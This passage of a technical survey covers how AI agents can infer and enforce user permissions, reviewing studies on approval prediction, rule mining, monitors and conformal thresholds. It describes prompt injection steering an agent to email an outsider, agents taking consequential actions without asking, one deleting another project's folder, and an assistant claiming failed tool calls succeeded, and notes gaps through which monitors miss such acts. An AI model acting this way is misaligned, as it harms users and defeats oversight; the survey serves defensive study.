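It is unclear how often this would happen, because the test did not hold back whole areas. Wu and colleagues split the questions into five groups and tested the predictor on each group after training it on the other four. If a participant's 20 questions were spread evenly, each area would have two or three, and removing a fifth of the questions would usually leave at least one from the same area as each test question. The 85.1 per cent therefore shows that the predictor can fill gaps between a person's answers when it has seen similar topics. It is weak evidence of how accurate the predictor would be in an area where the person has never answered, and the 49 per cent case happened even under these favourable conditions.

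A direct test of prediction in unseen areas would be to train on seven areas and predict the eighth. The results would probably vary from person to person. For 46.3 per cent of participants, the share of requests they allowed hardly differed between areas, so their answers in some areas might predict their answers in others well. But an assistant can't tell whether a new user is one of these people until it has asked them for permission in several areas.

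Participants also took the survey in one sitting, and none of their data was actually shared. They may answer differently a month later, or when real bank details are involved. In both this study and the phone study, the predictors were trained on what people said they would permit, not on decisions with consequences.

The predictor's errors in sensitive areas were mostly cautious. It refused 28.3 per cent of the finance requests that participants would have allowed, and 87.5 per cent of those for payment details. These errors do little harm if the agent asks the user whenever it predicts a refusal. The errors on social requests were more worrying, because the predictor granted 23.3 per cent of those that participants would have refused. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could set a stricter threshold for each sensitive area or exclude some types of data from prediction.

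An assistant that accurately predicts a person's decision still doesn't have their permission, especially when the prediction is based on strangers' answers. The "ask me next time" answers suggest that people often don't want an assistant to rely on predictions.

### Whether agents ask when they think they should

Wu and colleagues would put their predictor in the software around the agent, where the agent's language model can't directly access it. It would be simpler to let the agent decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well that works.

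The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Ten models judged each scenario five times, choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. Three computer science students also labelled the scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Then 48 of the scenarios became tasks in a simulated environment with tools. There, the models had to work out what to do without a proposed action, but they could always stop and ask the user.

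All ten models asked less often when they acted than when they judged. The table shows five of them, and its last two columns compare their judgments with the students' majority labels.

| Model | Chose to ask when judging | Asked when acting | Would act where students would not | Would hold back where students would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
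| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 54.8% | 19.4% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looked the most cautious as a judge but was among the least likely to ask when acting as an agent. A company that chose a model based on its judgments could easily pick the wrong one.

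Pochampally does not claim to know the cause. The acting task never mentioned permission, used a different response format, and let the model choose its own action, sometimes perhaps a milder one that needed no approval. Inability to follow rules is an unlikely explanation, because three of the models applied explicit written rules almost perfectly. The students are also a small reference group. They were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so when a model "should" have asked, often one student thought it didn't need to.

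A permission predictor can match people's answers fairly often without accounting for what they care about. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the benchmark, and it agreed with the students on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But the benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent, and the rule's decision changed in only nine pairs. The predictor from the data-sharing survey could be tested the same way, by changing only the recipient from a known client to a stranger and checking whether the prediction changes.

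Nine of the ten models would act when the students thought they shouldn't more often than they would hold back when the students thought they should act. Users' complaints show the same pattern. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways the user did not expect. The agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking in 276 of these accounts (4.2 per cent), and had asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2 per cent).

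These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents make either mistake. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and when Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures these users had met most often were not the most common ones on Reddit. The survey is better evidence of how serious the mistakes are. Participants rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered failing to ask more serious and harder to notice, so the 276 reports probably miss many cases that users never found out about.

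## Turning approvals into explicit rules

A predictor judges each request separately, so nobody can tell in advance what it will allow. People can read and check an explicit rule, but someone or something has to decide how broadly it applies. The 24 client files that the office assistant's user allowed could support a rule for one folder or a rule for any file sent outside the company. Only the broader rule would allow the payroll file to go to the accountant.

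Leaving the scope of an approval unstated does not work well either. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three widely used coding agents. Given only the user's original request, the checkers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond it. Spelling out what the user had authorised improved their decisions.

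### One approval, several widths

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that lets users choose how broadly an approval applies when they are asked for it. ConLeash checks calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. With such tools, an ordinary "Always allow" usually covers every later call to the same tool, whatever its arguments.

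ConLeash describes each call by four properties:

- the input scope, such as one exact file, its parent folder or anywhere on the computer
- the destination, such as the agent's own working memory, the internal network or the internet
- the sensitivity of the data
- the effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program

A new call φ falls within an earlier grant φ′ if every property does:

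$$\varphi\sqsubseteq\varphi'\iff l_i\sqsubseteq l_i'\ \wedge\ l_o\sqsubseteq l_o'\ \wedge\ \tau\subseteq\tau'\ \wedge\ E\subseteq E'$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the input scope, *l*ₒ the destination, τ the set of sensitivity labels and *E* the set of effects. The symbol ⊑ means "is contained in", so an exact file is contained in its parent folder, and the folder in the whole computer.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent answering a product enquiry tries to search the folder /project/sales/ for prices, and the user allows searches in that folder. The grant is then described as parent folder, agent's memory, not sensitive and read only. The next search there has the same description, so it runs without a prompt. Later the agent calls the same search tool on /home/. The effect is still reading, but the input scope is now the whole computer, which extends beyond the parent folder, so ConLeash prompts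 the user, whereas a tool-level "Always allow" would have let the search run.

When ConLeash asks the user for approval, it offers grants of different widths. For a call that reads one source file, the choices might be that file, its folder, or the folder above with everything in it. Choosing a wider path does not widen the permitted destination or effects. If several earlier rules cover a call, the most specific one applies, and if the most specific ones conflict, ConLeash asks again. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as one against sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no later approval overrides them. The sensitivity label follows data from file to file, so the agent can't get round such a prohibition by compressing a sensitive document first.

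When the office assistant asks for permission to send a contract, it might let the user approve sending only this contract to this client, or anything in the contracts folder to anyone at the client's firm. Under either option, it would have to ask again before sending the payroll file to the accountant, because the file is in a different folder and the accountant works for a different firm. The record alone couldn't show how broadly to describe a request, but here the user decides by choosing an option.

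Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 simulated sessions with 3,538 tool calls. A language model wrote the sessions from descriptions of 13 real tool servers, and the researchers reviewed them. In 203 sessions the agent stayed within its grants, in 640 it crossed a boundary, and in 141 it broke one of the user's prohibitions. ConLeash decided 98.2 per cent of the calls correctly. It flagged all 1,440 calls that crossed a boundary and 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. Some of its misses involved distinctions its vocabulary lacks. For example, it can't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because none of the four properties separates internal from external email addresses.

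The perfect score on boundary crossings shows that the language model reliably translates raw calls into the four properties. It isn't evidence that boundaries based on those properties match the ones users would set, because the researchers got the correct answers by describing each call in ConLeash's own terms and simulating its procedure.

In a second test, Li and colleagues replayed all 1,435 tool calls from 50 real sessions by six developers at two companies. They used the same four properties to label 291 of the calls as crossings. ConLeash caught 278 of these, "Always allow" caught none, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, caught six. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation. Auto mode is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves,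 not to track what a user has granted, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job.

In the real sessions, one call in five was a crossing, so a user would have seen between five and six prompts per session from the detected crossings alone. Translating a call into the four properties took 4.7 seconds on average, while the containment check took 8 milliseconds. In a small user study, participants chose lasting grants more often when the grants had a stated scope.

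### Rules mined from access logs

Large organisations had to work out rules from records long before AI agents existed. They may manage thousands of permissions for thousands of employees, and the rules go out of date. *Policy mining* reconstructs the rules from a log of past access requests. Many of these rules refer to attributes instead of names, as in "contractors may open files in the test environment".

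Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, point out that a mined rule must be able to grant more than the log shows. For example, an employee who has not yet opened this year's budget may still be entitled to it. But such a rule may also grant too much. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, explains why granting too much is worse than granting too little. People notice at once when they lack a permission they need, because they can't do their work, but an unneeded permission can go unnoticed until someone abuses it. His algorithm Rhapsody therefore mines only rules that meet set standards of significance, reliability and succinctness.

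His methods count each distinct request once, however often it occurs, because the available datasets didn't record how often requests occurred. For approvals, this would discard most of the evidence for routine actions, but it would also prevent a hundred habitual clicks on an identical prompt from counting as a hundred considered decisions.

In its standard form, the task is to find the smallest set of rules Π that covers every allowed request in the log, *S*⁺, and no denied one, *S*⁻:

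$$\min|\Pi|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{cov}(\Pi,S^+)=S^+,\quad \mathrm{cov}(\Pi,S^-)=\varnothing$$

Preferring fewer rules also means preferring broader ones. In this formula, only a recorded denial stops a rule from being too broad.

*Generation, Not Selection* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) uses a language model to propose the rules. The model can use the words "contractor" and "sandbox" to propose a plausible rule about the two, even if the log has only a few examples. A filter then discards every proposal that matches a recorded denial, and a standard algorithm picks a small set from the rest. The final rules therefore can't grant any request that was denied in the log, however bad the proposals are.

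The rules can still grant unseen requests that the organisation would deny. To test for this, the researchers held back a fifth of the data from two invented companies. An older method that looks only for patterns in the log produced rules that wrongly granted 4.8 per cent of the unseen requests that should have been denied in one company and 1.3 per cent in the other. Adding the language model's proposals cut these rates to 1.3 and 0.2 per cent. Each company had only nine true rules, so the error rates would probably be higher in a real office.

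Such a filter can be weak. The office assistant's user has never refused an email without an attachment, so the filter passes the rule "allow any email without an attachment, to anyone", even though all 300 approvals were for emails to colleagues.

The filter can also be too strict for human answers. A company's log records the decisions of a program, which gives the same answer every time. The user is less consistent, and a single refusal of an edit she usually allows would disqualify every rule that covers it.

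### Limits learned from past runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, learn rules without using approvals at all. Their system watches an agent during a staging period, in which people give it ordinary tasks, and assumes that nothing illegitimate happens in that time. It then builds its rules as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools. If a web search never came directly after listing a folder, the graph has no such step.
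2. It turns each call, with its inputs, time of day, length and duration, into a list of 150 numbers, and groups similar calls.
3. For each group it records the range of the numerical values and writes a text pattern that matches the inputs. A language model merges overlapping patterns.
4. After the staging period, a call must follow a path in the graph and fit one of the groups. Otherwise the system raises an alarm and may stop the agent.

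The test covered a research assistant and an IT support agent, each with 60 sample tasks for staging. On new tasks, the system caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly refused 8 of 80 legitimate runs. With only 20 violations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Some of the violations were also easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs.

In effect, this system treats whatever the agent tends to do (the support) as the approved region. If the office assistant had carried out its ten proposed deletions during a staging period, they would have become examples of permitted behaviour, even though the user would have refused six of them. Abaev and colleagues suggest leaving out rare inputs or having IT staff review them. This would help with unusual actions but not with common actions that people dislike.

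The text patterns are another weak point. With ten sample tasks, the pattern for one file-writing tool matched any text at all, and it became much tighter with 60. This is the opposite of pessimism, since less data gives the agent more freedom. Even with more data, a pattern can be far wider than its authors believe. Abaev and colleagues print an example that is supposed to restrict a research agent to text files in a folder about cars and to certain files in a folder about AI:

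`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The last alternative inside the brackets, `[^\s]*`, matches any string without spaces, so the rule lets the agent read ./payroll/salaries.txt and the two folder names have no effect. Anyone can find this error by reading the rule, but that is an advantage over a predictor only if someone does so.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) also learns from past runs, but it looks at where each argument came from. It is designed to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and a hidden instruction tells it to email lily.white@gmail.com. A list of permitted addresses would not block this email, because Lily is a legitimate recipient in other tasks and has to be on the list. The attack is detectable because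 her address came from untrusted text and the user had not asked for an email.

The system checks each action in up to three layers:

- A statistical classifier, trained on legitimate runs and on successful attacks, estimates the probability that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. Below 0.33 the action goes ahead, and from 0.66 upwards the system blocks it.
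- For actions in between, a lookup checks whether sensitive values such as recipients and account numbers appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source.
- A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

On 5,380 recorded runs from seven agents, Agent-Sentry let 96.4 per cent of the legitimate runs finish and blocked 96.8 per cent of the attacks. Only 3.1 per cent of decisions reached the language model. A competing system that uses fixed lists blocked slightly more attacks, 97.7 per cent, but let only 69.2 per cent of the legitimate runs finish.

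The system did much worse on tasks from other benchmarks, which it had not seen in training. It blocked about one legitimate run in three, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 3 to 9 per cent. In many of the new tasks, the user had asked for something like paying the bill in a certain file, so the account number legitimately came from an untrusted document. The classifier had learned its limit from users who phrased their requests differently, typing such details themselves, so it treated these runs as attacks.

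Sequeira and Iqbal identify another weakness: the agent itself reports where its arguments came from. The system checks some of these reports against the text, but an agent under attack may still report a false source. In a version they built with hand-made detectors instead of the classifier, the first layer allows any action that no rule covers. A permission system should ask the user in that case. It could also send unclear cases to the user instead of a language model, though the experiments did not test this.

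### How much evidence a rule needs

Unlike these methods, *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) counts how many decisions support a rule before applying it. A language model first translates each action into a record with eight fields, including the actor, data, recipient and tool, and fills them with values from a fixed list. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision, for example "refuse if the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation".

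After each batch of actions, the system receives feedback on which decisions were right. A language model then proposes up to 30 changes to the rulebook, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A checker rejects any rulebook in which an "allow" rule and a "refuse" rule could apply to the same action. From the remaining rulebooks, the system picks one that corrects past mistakes without reversing too many correct decisions.

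A new rule decides nothing at first. The system counts how many past cases agree with it, *s*, and how many contradict it, *c*, and treats them as random draws with an unknown error rate *q*. If every error rate was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then afterwards

$$q\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\;1+s)$$

The rule becomes active once an upper estimate of *q* falls below a limit, and becomes inactive again if later feedback raises the estimate above that limit.

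When nothing contradicts the rule, the calculation is short. The probability that its error rate exceeds *x* is

$$\Pr(q>x)=(1-x)^{s+1}$$

With 58 consistent decisions, the probability that the rule's error rate exceeds 5 per cent is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049, which is just enough for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent. The same confidence that it is below 1 per cent requires 298 decisions.

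These 95 per cent bounds are an illustration. Nguyen and colleagues used the median, the value that the error rate is as likely to exceed as not, and set the limit at 5 per cent. Thirteen consistent cases are enough to meet that limit, though the 95 per cent bound is then still 19 per cent. They chose the looser setting so that rules would become active with little feedback.

For the office assistant, an error of an "allow" rule is a false allow. Its record gives these estimates:

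| Kind of action | Allowed | Refused | Median error rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | 300 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.99% |
| Edit in a project folder | 58 | 2 | 4.4% | 10% |
| File sent to an outside client | 24 | 6 | 21% | 35% |
| Deletion | 4 | 6 | 59% | 80% |

Emails pass both the 5 and the 1 per cent limits. Project edits would pass the 5 per cent limit with the median but fail it with the 95 per cent bound. The user has refused two edits, so the edit rule needs 121 approvals to bring that bound down to 5 per cent. She has given 58. At the present rate, collecting the other 63 would take about 420 more requests, provided she refuses no more edits.

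The bound for edits is tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, which put the approval rate at 78 per cent or higher. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which answers vary as much as possible, while the Beta calculation uses the fact that refusals were rare. The Beta calculation also covers one rule at a time instead of all four together.

Both calculations assume that the rule existed before the evidence. In VEPA the language model writes a rule to fit past cases, and the same cases then count in its favour. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the counts too optimistic, and their results suggest that the effect is large. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to "allow" and "refuse". On actions that active rules decided, the final score was 0.81 on a set of safety problems and 0.76 on a set of unsafe interactions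 with tools. Since safe and unsafe cases were about equally common in both sets, these scores imply that roughly one decision in four or five was wrong. Rules with a 5 per cent error rate would have scored far higher. The scores include early rounds, when the rules were newer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

One remedy is to count only decisions made after the rule was written. For the office assistant, this would mean writing the rule for project edits, starting the count at zero, and continuing to ask. The researchers mention this option and note that it makes rules become active more slowly.

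### How the region grows with feedback

VEPA starts with no rules and refers every action to a fallback. Its coverage rose steadily as feedback arrived, and by the last round active rules decided about 80 to 89 per cent of new actions, depending on the benchmark. The number of rules that had passed the checker grew faster than the number of active rules, because many still lacked the evidence needed to become active. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA's score for covered actions reached 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best competing method, which keeps its lessons as notes in ordinary language.

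In the mixed test, VEPA's updates also turned 3.8 per cent of previously correct decisions into errors, compared with 8.5 per cent for that competitor. When the researchers let every checked rule take effect immediately, without waiting for evidence, the overall score fell by 0.03. Removing the checker, which screens out malformed and contradictory rules, lowered it by 0.13, so the checker mattered more for average accuracy than the evidence threshold did.

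People sometimes click the wrong button, so Nguyen and colleagues also flipped each feedback label with a probability of 10 per cent. VEPA scored 0.81, and the best competitor scored 0.77. When the false labels were all about prompt injections, the scores were 0.83 and 0.81.

The test with random errors scores only the actions that active rules decided, so it does not show how much coverage is lost to those errors, which matters for permissions. If one answer in ten is wrong, even a perfect rule will seem to err 10 per cent of the time, and with enough feedback it must fail a 5 per cent limit. It can pass early by luck, since its first 13 labels have a 25 per cent chance of all being correct. A user who misclicks more often than the limit allows will therefore eventually see all her prompts return.

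These experiments also used an unusually large amount of feedback, covering a random half of all actions, including those that a rule had already decided. An assistant that stops asking about emails gets no more answers about them, so the user's refusals can no longer switch the rule off. The obvious remedy is to have her review a small random sample. VEPA still scored 0.79 with feedback on 5 per cent of actions, so the sample may not need to be large. But a small sample is slow to reveal a change in her preferences. If she reviews one email in 20 and would now refuse one in ten, the first refusal comes after 200 emails on average.

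Old approvals further slow VEPA's response to changing preferences, because it gives them the same weight as new ones. After 300 approved emails, it would take nine refusals in a row to push the 95 per cent bound above 5 per cent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system designed to cope better with such changes. Hedwig uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for input, and it adjusts as their preferences change.

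### Who decides how wide a rule is

| System | What limits the possible rules | What sets the width | When no rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash | Four properties, plus paths and recipients | The user's choice at the prompt | Asks the user |
| AgentGuardian | The grouping method and the text patterns | Runs from the staging period | Raises an alarm or stops the agent |
| Agent-Sentry | A fixed list of features or detectors | Past runs labelled as legitimate or malicious | The version with detectors allows the action |
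| VEPA | Eight fields with fixed values | A language model's proposals, tested on feedback | Uses a fallback, in the tests a language model |

In all four systems, a rule can only use distinctions that the designer provided. If the rule vocabulary has no value for payroll data, feedback can't produce a rule that treats payroll files differently from other files. ConLeash can't express "allow this for today", so a user who means only today has to grant either too little or too much.

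Data can show that a rule is too wide only where the record contains refusals. The 300 approved emails all fit both "allow emails to colleagues" and "allow emails to anyone", with no cases against either rule, so the Beta calculation gives both an upper bound of 0.99 per cent. That bound applies only to emails like those in the record, which includes none to strangers, so it is not valid for the wider rule. Another thousand approvals of the same kind would lower both bounds but still not distinguish between the two rules.

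The user can separate them and has the authority to grant one without the other, but that does not make her good at writing rules. In an experiment with 113 people, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of supervising the same simulated day of agent actions. Some participants were asked to approve every action, some answered only the prompts that an automatic reviewer passed on, and some set four standing rules in advance. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants with rules decided only whether each category of action should run, stop or lead to a prompt. The researchers had fixed the categories, so the result may reflect badly drawn categories as much as bad choices. ConLeash asks the user how broad a rule should be when a concrete action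 is on the screen, which is probably easier than foreseeing a whole day.

A system could combine these strengths, although none of the four does. It would use the data to decide when a rule is worth proposing, and the user would decide whether to grant it and how widely. After enough approved edits, the assistant could ask once for permission to edit files in the project folder without checking each time, and show her the two edits she refused. It has no approvals for the payroll file, so it would ask about that file.

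## Measuring the approved region and how far beyond it is safe

An assistant can stay within the approved region only if there is a way to measure whether a new action lies inside it. Checking whether the action is in the model's support, meaning that it has nonzero probability, doesn't help, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, including an email that sends the payroll file to a stranger. A usable measure therefore needs a threshold or a distance, which someone has to choose.

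The main candidates for measuring the approved region are counts, distances, densities, disagreement between models, and conformal thresholds. Distances, densities and disagreement measure only how familiar an action is, not whether the user approves of it, so developers should calculate them from allowed actions and check the refusals separately.

### Counts over typed fields

The simplest way to measure the approved region is to describe each action by a few typed fields, such as recipient, data and tool, and count how many earlier actions with matching fields people approved or refused. Anyone can check these counts against the log and use them to calculate an upper bound on the chance of refusal.

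Eight fields with five values each make 390,625 combinations, so 400 decisions can cover at most about one in a thousand of them. Developers therefore merge combinations into groups and count the decisions in each group, but a group's count can hide a rare but dangerous kind of case.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, worked out how much it can hide. They studied agents under prompt injection and sorted the arguments of each tool call by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. Let *V*(*r*) be the share of arguments with role *r* that an attack has changed and the system lets through, and *p*_r the share of all arguments that have this role. If the system keeps the average over all arguments below α, then

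$$V(r)\le\frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

A limit on the average error rate can't give a better guarantee for any one role, because all the errors may fall on that role. Targets made up about 12 per cent of the arguments, so a 1 per cent limit on the average allows errors in about 8 per cent of targets. In one test with a 10 per cent limit, the system let through only 2.9 per cent overall, but that included every target an attack had changed.

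Deletions make up 2.5 per cent of the office assistant's requests. A system could therefore meet a 1 per cent limit on false allows across all requests while wrongly allowing 40 per cent of deletions, if it made no other false allows. Rahman and colleagues set a separate limit for each role, and a permission system could do the same for each kind of action if it has enough answers about each.

Counts also fail when a field takes a value that nobody has seen. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that hid more and more tool names from several detectors, as if the tools were new. The score of one neural network detector fell from 0.936 to 0.674, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that ignored tools stayed at 0.830. Once about half of the tool names were hidden, knowing the rest no longer gave any advantage.

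### Distance to approved cases

A distance needs no fixed fields. A neural network turns each action into a list of numbers, *z*, and the measure is the distance to the nearest approved case *z*_i:

$$d(z)=\min_i\lVert z-z_i\rVert$$

A common variant, the Mahalanobis distance, starts from the average μ of the approved cases and takes account of how much they vary in each direction, using their covariance matrix Σ:

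$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

With a single number, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If approved attachments average 200 kilobytes with a standard deviation of 50, a brochure of 400 kilobytes has a distance of 4 and looks strange. A payroll file of 210 kilobytes has a distance of 0.2 and looks normal. The distance reflects only the differences that the numbers capture, which may not be the ones the user cares about.

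*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. The detector compares every step of a run with successful runs and scores the run by its largest distance. It also predicts which step went wrong. In this benchmark the faulty step tends to come near the end, so baselines that use only a step's position can benefit from that pattern. Without a comparison to these baselines, a distance measure can appear to identify an agent's mistakes when it mostly reflects where they occur.

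### Density and perplexity

A generative model can estimate how probable an action is. For a text of *n* tokens *w* (words or parts of words), the usual output is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model's average uncertainty about the next token was the same as in a choice among five equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text is familiar from the model's training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that, for one family of models with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often a text's word sequences occurred in that data. Commands that delete an entire folder appear in many programming tutorials, so they can have low perplexity even if the user has never allowed one.

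Training the density model only on approved actions would remove this problem but leave another. *Trust The Typical* (2026) notes that density models can give unfamiliar inputs a high likelihood when the data have many dimensions. This can happen even if the model is exactly right. For example, a bell curve in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units away, because the deviations in all 100 dimensions add up. The density at the centre is about *e*⁵⁰ times that at a typical sample. A rule that accepts everything above a certain density would therefore accept the centre whenever it accepted typical samples, even though practically no sample falls there.

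### Disagreement among several models

One can also train several models on the same record, each from a different random start, and measure how much their predictions differ. If the predictions agree, the record presumably determines the answer. Disagreement means that the record leaves a gap, which the models have filled differently.

This worked for robots in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). A language model sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up a table, and the learned Q-functions overvalued some of them. The variance among several Q-functions was about ten times as large for such proposals as for familiar ones, so a threshold on the variance could catch them. To set the threshold, the researchers generated 100,000 invalid examples for each skill. This was easy because it is obvious that the arm can't lift a table, but there is no comparable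 list of everything an office worker would refuse.

Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, asked a language model the same question with 20 different prompts, and in some scenarios it never chose the correct answer. In those scenarios, the answers agree just as strongly as when the model is right.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures catch failures nobody had prepared for. They trained guard models, which read conversations and flag unsafe behaviour, on data with no examples of seven kinds of failure. For instance, tool calls always succeeded in the training data, but in one test set they failed and the assistant told the user they had worked.

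The guard models often missed the new failures. Combining them with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance raised the share caught from 39 to 45 per cent, a larger gain than using a guard model 20 times the size. More than half still went undetected, so an action that looks familiar to all these measures may not be safe. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations made unfamiliar by translation into Swahili. Flagging a harmless request is a less serious mistake for permissions, because the assistant only has to ask an extra question.

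### Conformal thresholds

Whatever the score, someone still has to decide how high is too high. *Conformal* methods choose the threshold from past cases with known answers. For permissions, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside *n* past requests that played no part in building the score, together with the user's answers.
2. For each possible threshold τ, count the false allows *k*(τ), meaning the requests with a risk score of at most τ that she refused.
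3. Choose the highest τ for which

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

This guarantees that the next request has at most a probability α of being a false allow, averaged over the possible sets of past requests. The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, but it requires the new request to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The added 1 treats the new request as an error. The smallest limit anyone can certify is therefore 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1 per cent takes at least 99 answers. With 299 answers, the threshold can let through two of the refused requests and still meet that limit. For 95 per cent confidence that the threshold in use meets the limit, the assistant needs about 300 answers without a false allow. Rahman and colleagues ran short of data for credentials, which are rare in tool calls. The combined data from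 six language models contained only about 91 credentials, enough for a limit of about 3 per cent.

A poor score means more questions for the user. When Rahman and colleagues removed the copied text that their detector relied on, it did worse than guessing. After recalibration, the method still kept violations of the target role below 0.1 per cent, but only by blocking or changing 84 per cent of the harmless fields. A simpler fixed threshold that was not recalibrated let through 4.8 per cent on average and 60 per cent in the worst case.

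The guarantee also weakens when requests change. If the old and new requests have distributions *P* and *Q*, the limit becomes

$$\alpha+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any set of cases. A 1 per cent limit thus becomes 21 per cent if the distance is 0.2. A new model, a new tool or a change of job can all shift the requests, and the distance is usually unknown. The only way to restore the original limit is to collect fresh answers.

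Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used a conformal threshold to decide whether a phone agent may carry out each tap or swipe. They write that with α at 0.01, no more than 1 per cent of the agent's autonomous actions will be harmful on average. But their formula only limits harmful executed actions to an average of 1 per cent of all the actions the agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. If the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5 per cent of the actions it carries out could be harmful.

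CORA intervened correctly in 79.8 per cent of 150 phone tasks designed to lead agents into harm, compared with 44.4 per cent for the agent alone. But the harm rate was slightly higher with CORA, at 4.37 per cent against 3.58 per cent. The guarantee did not cover these tasks because they came from outside the calibration data.

### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

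1. A language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence.
3. From 400 scenarios with known correct answers, the researchers calculate a cut-off that the correct option's confidence reaches in the desired share of cases.
4. The robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts, and otherwise it asks.

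Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the model's confidence is 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the person means. A rule that picks the most confident option would have chosen the plastic bowl without asking.

Ren and colleagues compared this with a robot that never asked and with a simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their total reaches a set level. They tuned the simpler method to plan equally well:

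| Task | Method | Correct plans | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 0% |
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets, but the robot asked many questions. In the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards the last options on the list, KnowNo still met the kitchen target but asked 86 per cent of the time. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, and a better model would leave fewer options above the cut-off.

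Collecting the 400 answers took only an hour and a half of labelling for single-step tasks. The guarantee assumes that later scenarios come from the same distribution and that the person answers correctly. An assistant can also meet its target with 85 per cent correct decisions, which would be too few to protect a payroll file. Limiting false allows to 1 per cent would require a lower cut-off, so the assistant would have to ask even more questions.

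### Neighbourhoods of recorded actions

An assistant that only repeats approved actions exactly will ask about nearly everything, so it has to go somewhat beyond the record. The neighbourhood constraint that Mao and colleagues propose gives one answer to how far. In situation *s*, it allows every action within a radius ε of a recorded one:

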